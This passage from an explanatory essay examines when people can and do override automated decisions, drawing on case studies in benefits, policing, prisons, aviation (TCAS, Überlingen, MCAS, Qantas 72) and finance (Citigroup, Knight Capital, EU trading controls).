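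Disagreeing with an automated decision can also count against an employee's performance. NaviHealth's reported target, described earlier, was to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. Suppose the target applies to an employee's whole caseload of 50 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days. The projections add up to 1,000 days, so the employee can exceed them by 10 days. If two patients each need five more days, that allowance is gone. The employee may be free to extend any single stay, but extending a third patient's stay could mean missing the target.

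A target like this also makes the projections look more accurate than they are. If staff end patients' stays close to the projected date, the recorded stays will be about as long as the model predicted, whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The plaintiffs allege that very few patients appealed their denials, but that more than 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. As with the Australian reviews, that percentage covers only people who complained, and they probably had stronger cases than most. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. According to the policy documents customers received, clinical staff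 and physicians would make the decisions. According to Potter, no court had established by September 2026 that the tool decided anyone's coverage.

### Loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about factories, power stations and aircraft, describes how operators gradually lose the skills they need to take over from automation. Designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has spent several years only watching will be out of practice when the automation fails, and failures tend to come in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal operation.

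Bainbridge concluded that the more reliable the automation is, the more an organisation has to spend on training, because operators get so little practice on the job. She also concluded that a new system can seem safer than it is, because its first operators learned their skills by doing the work manually, which their successors will not have done.

There is similar evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of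 the fall.

An override rule can become less useful the longer it goes unused, because people lose the skill to make the decision themselves. If the Australian parliament restores the override in aged care, many assessors who joined after November 2025 will never have set a funding level themselves. They will know how to interview an older person but will have had little practice judging whether level 4 or level 5 is right.

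### Unequal blame

Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials also defer to software to protect themselves. An official who wrongly overrides the software has to explain the decision alone, perhaps to a disciplinary panel or the press, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the protocol and have the error treated as a known limitation of the statistics. The argument is based on legal scholarship, audits and theories of bureaucracy, not on measurements of how strongly officials respond to this incentive.

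Catalonia's prisons use a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, escape, or harm themselves or others. Suppose it rates a man as high risk, but staff who have worked with him for three years think he is ready for weekend leave. If they approve the leave and he attacks someone, news reports will mention the high rating. If they refuse and he would have returned without incident, nobody will find out that they were wrong. Staff who want to avoid blame will therefore follow high ratings, but they can reject low ones fairly safely. Judges, who often override risk scores in some courts, may find it easier to disagree because giving reasons is already part of their job.

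Fear of blame is a weaker explanation for what happens in VioGén. Spanish officers can only raise a risk level, and an unnecessary increase uses some patrol hours, while a missed danger can lead to a woman's death. If officers mainly feared blame, many would raise levels just in case, but they keep the software's level 95% of the time. This suggests that workload, trust in the system or real agreement matters more, unless officers believe that following the software protects them from blame even if a woman is killed.

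### What the override rates show

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same number, as did officials who spoke to the New York Times in 2024. Martínez Cristóbal repeated it from Eticas in 2026. The matching figures may come from separate counts, or from one measurement that has been repeated for more than a decade.

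*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the government announced changes to the system in January 2025, after officials had faced questions about its effectiveness. The new version, in force since 30 June 2025, abolished the lowest risk level, "no risk detected", partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the interior ministry is now preparing another protocol for the next government to introduce, with new risk factors based on dozens of murders and attempted murders. These changes may improve the risk levels, but they do little to help officers disagree with them. No override rate for the new version seems to be public.

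The override rate was even lower in Poland. From 2014, job centres there used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that staff had changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases. The heavy caseloads and nervous managers described earlier probably contributed to the low rate. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government scrapped the profiling in 2019.

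It is tempting to conclude from such numbers that nobody was checking. But a low override rate is also what an accurate system would produce. Consider two police stations that each handle 1,000 cases and raise the level in 50 of them:

| | Station A | Station B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels that were too low | 50 | 200 |
| Levels that officers raised | 50 | 50 |
| Raised levels that had been too low | 50 | 10 |
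| Dangerous cases missed | 0 | 190 |

Officers at both stations accept 95% of the levels. Those at station A read every file and correct every level that is too low, while those at station B do no better than chance at picking which levels to change. A third station could have the same rate because its officers, like the caseworkers in Ontario, change answers on the form until they get the level they want.

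What happened to the women afterwards is better evidence. According to the interior ministry's figures in The Star, about 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. Those rates are worrying for the two lowest levels, but they don't show that officers should have overridden the levels, because officers would have needed some way to tell which women would go on to report further harm.

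The New York Times also found that VioGén had rated 55 of 98 women in a judicial review of killings as being at negligible or low risk. In March 2026 the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) said that three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk. But most women in the system are at the lower levels. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that only 1% of active cases are at high or extreme risk. Even if the women in that 1% were 20 times as likely to be killed as the others, about 83% of the killings would still happen among the other 99%. A system can therefore rank danger fairly well and still place most of the victims at its lower levels. The share of cases rated high or extreme may also be too small, which is why the regional government wants a review of the algorithms.

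The evidence on overrides is vaguer for RisCanvi. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals' evaluations match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, but gives no percentage. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. If so, frequent agreement is less worrying. But according to Martínez Cristóbal's summary, an audit by the data firm Dribia found that the full assessment missed about 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently.

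The Catalan government had set its prisoner risk tool to avoid labelling harmless prisoners as dangerous, which means it misses more of the dangerous ones. Human experts may miss many cases too, because violent reoffending is hard to predict. Often, staff had no current score to override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired after six months. The government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

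An agency has to look at individual cases to find out whether officers rarely override the form because it is accurate or because they neglect to check it. It could pick files in which the officer had recorded a danger that the form doesn't cover, such as a recent threat to a neighbour, and count how often the officer raised the level. It could also give officers practice files with known errors and see how many they catch.

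### Who answers for the mistake

When an override exists but people rarely use it, blame for a bad decision can fall on the person who could have overridden it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the nearest person protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention settled on the operators and pilots.

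The economist Dan Davies described the other, the accountability sink, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). Nobody can be made to answer for a decision in such an arrangement, because the people who carry it out cannot change it and the people who could change it never hear from those it affects. One of his examples is from Schiphol airport in 1999, where airline staff put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following an order, and the officials behind it were applying a general rule about imports, so nobody had judged that shredding the squirrels was sensible.

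In a moral crumple zone, the blame falls on the wrong person, or on someone who deserves only part of it, while in an accountability sink nobody takes the blame. If the press blames a police officer for a woman's death after VioGén rated her at low risk, the case needs an investigation that also covers the form, the workload and the choice of risk factors. A patient stuck in an accountability sink needs to reach someone with the power to change the result.

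The same system can produce both an accountability sink, where no one can be held responsible for a decision, and a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In ProPublica's account of Cigna, a patient whose claim was denied faced something close to a sink. The doctor who signed the denial had not read the file, the software had only matched codes against a list, and the people who wrote the list had never seen the patient. If a medical board then disciplined the doctor but left the batch process alone, the doctor would become a crumple zone, though not a wholly innocent one, since a doctor can refuse to sign. How much blame the doctor deserves depends on what the consequences of refusing would have been.

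Davies proposes that people should be accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it. A rarely used override makes that ability hard to judge, because on paper the official could have changed every result. After something goes wrong, an employer can ask why nobody used the override, even if using it meant an extra report, a missed target and an argument with a supervisor.

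## Aircraft and other machines that act within seconds

An airline crew on a collision course may have about 35 seconds to act, and no tribunal can undo a wrong decision afterwards. A Spanish police officer who doubts a risk level has time to reread the form, telephone the woman or ask a colleague. The crew also cannot stop the aircraft in the air while people find out what went wrong, the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

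People's judgement is worse when they have only seconds to act. That is a reason to have them obey the machine, but they also have less chance to catch its errors, which is a reason to let them switch it off. Both human misjudgement and machine error have caused fatal accidents in aviation.

### How TCAS moves two aircraft apart

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, as a last defence for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the controller, by exchanging radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its logic, which in simplified form runs as follows:

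1. TCAS projects both flight paths forward. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, the crew hears "traffic, traffic".
2. If the danger grows, TCAS compares a climb with a descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react, and picks whichever leaves the larger vertical gap.
3. It then issues the gentlest command in that direction that gives enough separation, such as "descend" at 1,500 feet a minute.

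The two aircraft also exchange their chosen directions over a data link, so that one climbs while the other descends. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address switches.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will meet in 35 seconds. TCAS commands crew A to descend and crew B to climb, both at 1,500 feet a minute, and crew A obeys. After five seconds of reaction time, 30 seconds remain, enough for each aircraft to move 750 feet if we ignore the time it takes to build up speed.

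| What crew B does | Vertical gap when the aircraft meet |
| --- | --- |
| Climbs as commanded | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends at 1,500 feet a minute | 0 feet |

If neither aircraft had TCAS and crew B had descended on its own, the gap would have been 750 feet. Crew B's descent is fatal only because crew A is obeying TCAS. The systems in benefits and care are different, because a caseworker who restores £70 to one tenant does not make a colleague's correct decision wrong.

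### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Nobody survived. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
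| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb command, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order and places the Boeing on the wrong side |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
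| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning. The controller's order to descend came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations also showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

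The Tupolev crew had reasons for its choice. Its operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and under international guidance, pilots were to use their "best judgement and full authority". The crew could also see the other aircraft on a display, but this did not help much. While the controller was repeating the order, the navigator said the Boeing was going to pass beneath them.

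TCAS could have reversed both commands only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost together. Engineers had designed an improvement before the accident. In a simulation, it reversed the commands in time to avoid the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new command too. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, works better in encounters that are getting worse and changes a confusing command that some pilots had answered by moving the wrong way (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018).

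### The rule since Überlingen, and how often pilots follow it

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS command even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures in 2003. According to OPSGROUP, a membership group for flight crews and operators, pilots must now follow the command unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. American rules also let crews decline if they can definitely see the other aircraft and are sure of passing it safely.

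On most aircraft, TCAS commands, called "resolution advisories", take effect only if a pilot flies them, but the rule makes them binding. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The exceptions for terrain and stalls fit this reasoning, because they cover dangers that a crew may know about but TCAS may not detect.

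Many pilots still do not comply fully. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace. They work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. Eight seconds after a command, the responses were:

| Command | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
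| Climb | 29% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All of these | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

About 90% of aircraft responded in the right direction, though many responded too slowly. Crews in level flight, like both crews at Überlingen, did worst. Of the 38 crews that received a climb or descend command while level, two followed it properly and 24 did not respond.

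OPSGROUP and IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, cite a much higher figure from the same research, that 34% of aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the command. That figure comes from a stricter method, which ignores how the aircraft was moving when the command came. A jet that is climbing fast when TCAS commands it to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, even though the pilot has begun to slow the climb. The method behind the table counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the stricter method counts too many opposite responses, but they want data from the aircraft themselves to confirm it.

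Following a descend command seems to increase the vertical distance between aircraft. In close encounters, aircraft that followed the command passed an average of 393 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 250 feet for those that did not respond. The one aircraft that went the opposite way passed within 69 feet. The averages are rough because these three groups included only 15 aircraft.

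The radar study did not examine why pilots fail to comply. Poor training may be part of the reason. In *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5% of pilots who had not followed a command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Unnecessary alerts may also contribute. Katz and colleagues describe them as a persistent problem in crowded airspace, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that repeated false alerts lead some crews to switch the commands off. This seems to be rare in Europe, where 0.6% of airline flights during a two-week period had the commands switched off for at least five minutes at higher altitudes. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of those crews had selected the wrong setting by mistake.

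In 84% of the European encounters, only one aircraft received a command. A pilot who ignored it gave up some protection but did not interfere with another crew's manoeuvre. However, the pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether the other crew has received a matching command, which weakens the case for a looser rule.

Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot, rather than the pilot, fly the TCAS command. According to 50SkyShades, Airbus fitted it to the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or wrongly. The airline association IATA planned to add compliance measures to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could track their own crews.

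Obeying TCAS helps only when it issues a command, and it issues none below about 1,000 feet, where an aircraft told to descend could hit the ground. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at around 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's crew had heard TCAS announce "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds earlier, but it issued no command.

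### MCAS and the 737 MAX

One crew at Überlingen did not follow sound automated commands, whereas two Boeing 737 MAX crews could not stop the automation when it was wrong.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling in some rare conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate, hoping to avoid extra pilot training, as the pilot Albright (2019) explains in a case study. When the aircraft seemed close to a stall, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. To detect an approaching stall, it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which air meets the wing.

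On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, because somebody had calibrated it wrongly and maintenance staff had not noticed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in normal flight, for up to about ten seconds at a time. The captain could stop it with a thumb switch, but it restarted five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

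An override existed. Pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", in which the stabiliser moves when it should not:

1. Hold the control column firmly and disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle.
2. If the movement continues, flip two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnect the electric motor.
3. Adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing assumed that crews would recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser and begin to respond within four seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators listed false assumptions about pilots' responses among the causes of the Lion Air crash.

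Several things made the fault hard to recognise. A runaway stabiliser usually moves continuously, but MCAS stopped and started. Pulling back on the control column had stopped a runaway on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The crew's manuals did not mention MCAS. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, as well as airspeed and altitude warnings. Each pointed to a different problem. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors was not working.

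The crew who flew the aircraft the previous evening faced the same fault and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, so three people could work on the problem, but they still took more than three minutes to identify it and use the cutout switches. The procedure could work, but only if the crew kept the aircraft under control long enough to think of it.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American regulator reminded pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the switches to disconnect the motor about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel by hand. They reconnected the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, while American investigators said that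 the crew's failure to reduce engine power deserved more attention. Both explanations can be true, since the pilots left the power too high and the procedure they had learned depended on a wheel that high speed could make impossible to turn.

Boeing then redesigned MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. The pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The redesign makes it easier for the crew to override MCAS, but its main effect is that the software checks for a faulty sensor before it acts, so the crew has less to diagnose.

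### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Many newer airliners have computers between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. Aircraft manufacturers have to decide how these computers respond when a pilot commands a dangerous maneuver.

Airbus generally uses hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back. They also prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity). Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel resists, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

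When a crew suddenly sees a mountain ahead, a hard limit lets the pilot pull up as hard as possible without judging where the stall begins. Supporters of soft limits point to China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Its pilots pulled about 5 g to recover, twice the load the aircraft was designed to bear in service, and everyone survived. A hard limit might have prevented that recovery, but it might also have prevented the dive.

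Hard limits also depend on good sensor data. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the computers turned off stall protection, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. On Qantas Flight 72, the protection stayed on and acted on false data.

Flight 72 was an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air-data units began sending brief, false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers could filter out a single spike, but not a second one that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. They accepted the false reading and forced the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It dropped 650 feet, and a few minutes later another false reading caused a smaller drop. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew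 were injured, 12 people seriously.

Here the captain had better information than the computers. An airliner in steady, level cruise with normal airspeed is not about to stall, and a soft limit, which pilots can overcome, would have let the captain hold the nose up. But it would have offered less protection on every other flight where a pilot made a mistake, and Australian investigators noted that this design flaw had caused only one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Accident records do not show clearly which design is safer overall, because aircraft with hard and soft limits also differ in age, routes and pilot training.

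Having three sensors does not remove the problem. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position. The computers rejected the correct one and pushed the aircraft into a descent of about 4,000 feet. The crew recovered after switching off some of the air-data units, which put the computers in a mode without the protection that had caused the descent. European regulators then made a similar step an emergency procedure for the A320 family, so pilots can disable even Airbus's hard limit if they know which units to turn off.

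The most recent case was in October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 dropped suddenly and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight-control computers, and in November it called for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft.

### Taking control from an F-16 pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because a hard turn makes them faint or they lose track of which way is up. These crashes once accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

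The US Air Force began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. When it calculates that a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and the jet dived from about 17,000 feet while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. The system pulled the jet out of the dive. By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

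An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so a warning would not have been enough. The designers still ranked preventing crashes below avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. A pilot who is flying low on purpose can hold down a switch to stop it. The system is binding only on a pilot who cannot use that switch, and such a pilot cannot judge what the aircraft should do.

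### When it is safer to obey

The time available matters mainly relative to how long people need to diagnose a fault. Three minutes was enough to identify the MCAS fault, but a crew that took ten seconds to begin responding could be too late. When a crew has too little time to diagnose a fault, an override helps only if the pilots have practised it until they hardly need to think, and pilots who rarely fly by hand fall out of practice.

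Another reason to obey TCAS is that it coordinates the two aircraft. Even if pilots were as good as TCAS at choosing a direction, two crews deciding separately could both choose to descend. This is a strong argument for the TCAS rule, but it does not apply to most other systems. A crew that switches off MCAS puts no other aircraft in danger. Überlingen is therefore a poor precedent for denying overrides to a nurse or a benefits officer, whose decisions do not have to be coordinated with anyone else's in this way.

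The more power a machine has over the controls, the better its data should be. The original MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. TCAS uses altitude reports from both aircraft and commands only manoeuvres that airliners can fly safely. Obeying a wrong TCAS command is usually much less dangerous than letting a system keep pushing the aircraft towards the ground.

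People also need a way to tell a fault from a correct alarm. The Tupolev's crew had no reliable way to do this at night, with half a minute left and a controller giving the wrong position for the other aircraft. The captain of Flight 72 could tell at once, because the aircraft had been flying normally. The Lion Air pilots had some evidence of a bad sensor, because the captain's instruments disagreed with the first officer's, but nobody had told them that one bad sensor could move the tail.

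## Finance: trading controls, forced sales and self-executing contracts

Unlike the Lion Air pilots, who were fighting software that was wrong, a trader at Citigroup in London made a mistake on 2 May 2022 and dismissed the software's correct warnings with one click.

Trading firms check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and traders cannot override some of those checks. Other automated decisions in finance are also binding. Lenders use software that sells a borrower's assets when those assets lose too much value, some contracts are programs that execute automatically, and banks freeze accounts that their monitoring systems flag. Credit models are often less binding, because lending officers at some banks can override them.

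### An order more than 7,000 times too large

Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

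The trader did check the total, but the field they checked was faulty that morning. It normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

A window then opened with 711 warnings. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's large banks and investment firms, counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft warnings. The trader could see only 18 lines without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", which dismissed all 646. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

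| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the next system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. BaFin, the German regulator, fined Citigroup's European arm almost €13 million for lacking effective trading limits (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

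The Citigroup trader was wrong about the size of the order and the software had the right figure, so the override could only do harm. Unlike the housing caseworker with the lease, the trader had no private information.

The firm had made that override very easy. One soft warning covered the total value of the basket, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed had failed, it showed only that the total could not be found. The hard blocks were also too loose. One stopped any single order above $2 billion, but the 291 orders that got past the blocks averaged about $670 million, more than 11 times the size of the whole intended sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. That block, set at $4 billion in 2022, would have cancelled the whole basket. The London desk got the same block 11 days after the error.

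The same trader stopped the selling. Two teams were supposed to monitor live orders. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07 on a risk screen from a different system, which proved more useful than the 711 warnings in one window. The screen should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices, but it showed a fast-growing bet in the opposite direction.

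### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Ten years earlier, the American broker Knight Capital had the opposite problem. Its software sent millions of unintended orders, and its staff took about 45 minutes to stop it.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a software update. Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the missed server started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

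Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. In the 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started Power Peg on those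 servers too.

The orders were going out too fast for staff to override them one by one. Staff needed to shut the system down, which they could have done without knowing what was wrong with it. They had reasons to hesitate, since Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares and disconnecting would have interrupted its customers' business. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. With a simple rule such as "disconnect if an account exceeds ten times its limit", they would not have had to make that decision themselves.

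### What the rules require of limits and stop controls

Knight broke an American rule that was already in force, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and catch orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

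Brokers have some freedom in how they meet these requirements. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American broker regulator FINRA, says that when an order triggers a soft warning, it is good practice for staff to record why they released it and for a supervisor to check later whether the reasons were sound. This resembles the report that Spanish police officers must write when they reject a VioGén level, but a trader's pause of a few minutes is usually much less of a burden than an hour of police time.

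European rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

- **Limits on orders:** automatic controls on price, value, volume and the number of messages sent to an exchange.
- **Automatic disabling:** a system that switches off after a set number of repeated executions and stays off until a designated employee turns it on again.
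- **A kill function:** the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately.
- **Fast alerts:** a warning to monitoring staff within five seconds of a relevant event.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential to orderly markets. But the function cancels only orders that have not yet traded, so it would not have recovered the $1.4 billion of shares Citigroup had already sold. It would also have done little at Knight, where the software kept sending new orders, unless somebody also disconnected the system. Automatic disabling deals with that kind of fault more directly because nobody has to notice it first.

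A firm may override its own hard block on an order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot override the block alone. This arrangement suits typing errors particularly well, because the person who made the mistake is least likely to notice it.

Soft warnings carry no such requirement, so a trader may be able to dismiss them on their own. In February 2026, ESMA told national regulators that hard blocks are mandatory and soft warnings are strongly recommended, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS. ESMA's briefing is not itself binding.

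### Why lenders sell when prices fall

Trading controls stop a firm from making a trade. In a forced sale, or liquidation, software makes a trade that the owner does not want.

Suppose a woman has $10,000, borrows $90,000 and buys one bitcoin for $100,000. The bitcoin is the collateral, which the lender can sell if the loan is in danger. The loan agreement says that her own share must stay above 5% of the bitcoin's value. If the price is *P*, her share is *P* − 90,000, so the software sells when:

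*P* − 90,000 < 0.05 × *P*, which means *P* < $94,737

A fall of about 5.3% is enough to trigger the sale. If the software sells at $94,700, the lender gets its $90,000 back and the woman keeps $4,700 before fees, a loss of 53% of her money. If the price returns to $100,000 the next morning, she gets none of the recovery.

The lender has good reason not to wait. If the price recovers, the borrower keeps the gain, and the lender still receives only the $90,000 and its interest. If the price falls to $88,000, the collateral no longer covers the loan, and the lender may lose $2,000. Many crypto traders use futures contracts instead of borrowing money, but the exchange that guarantees those contracts faces much the same choice.

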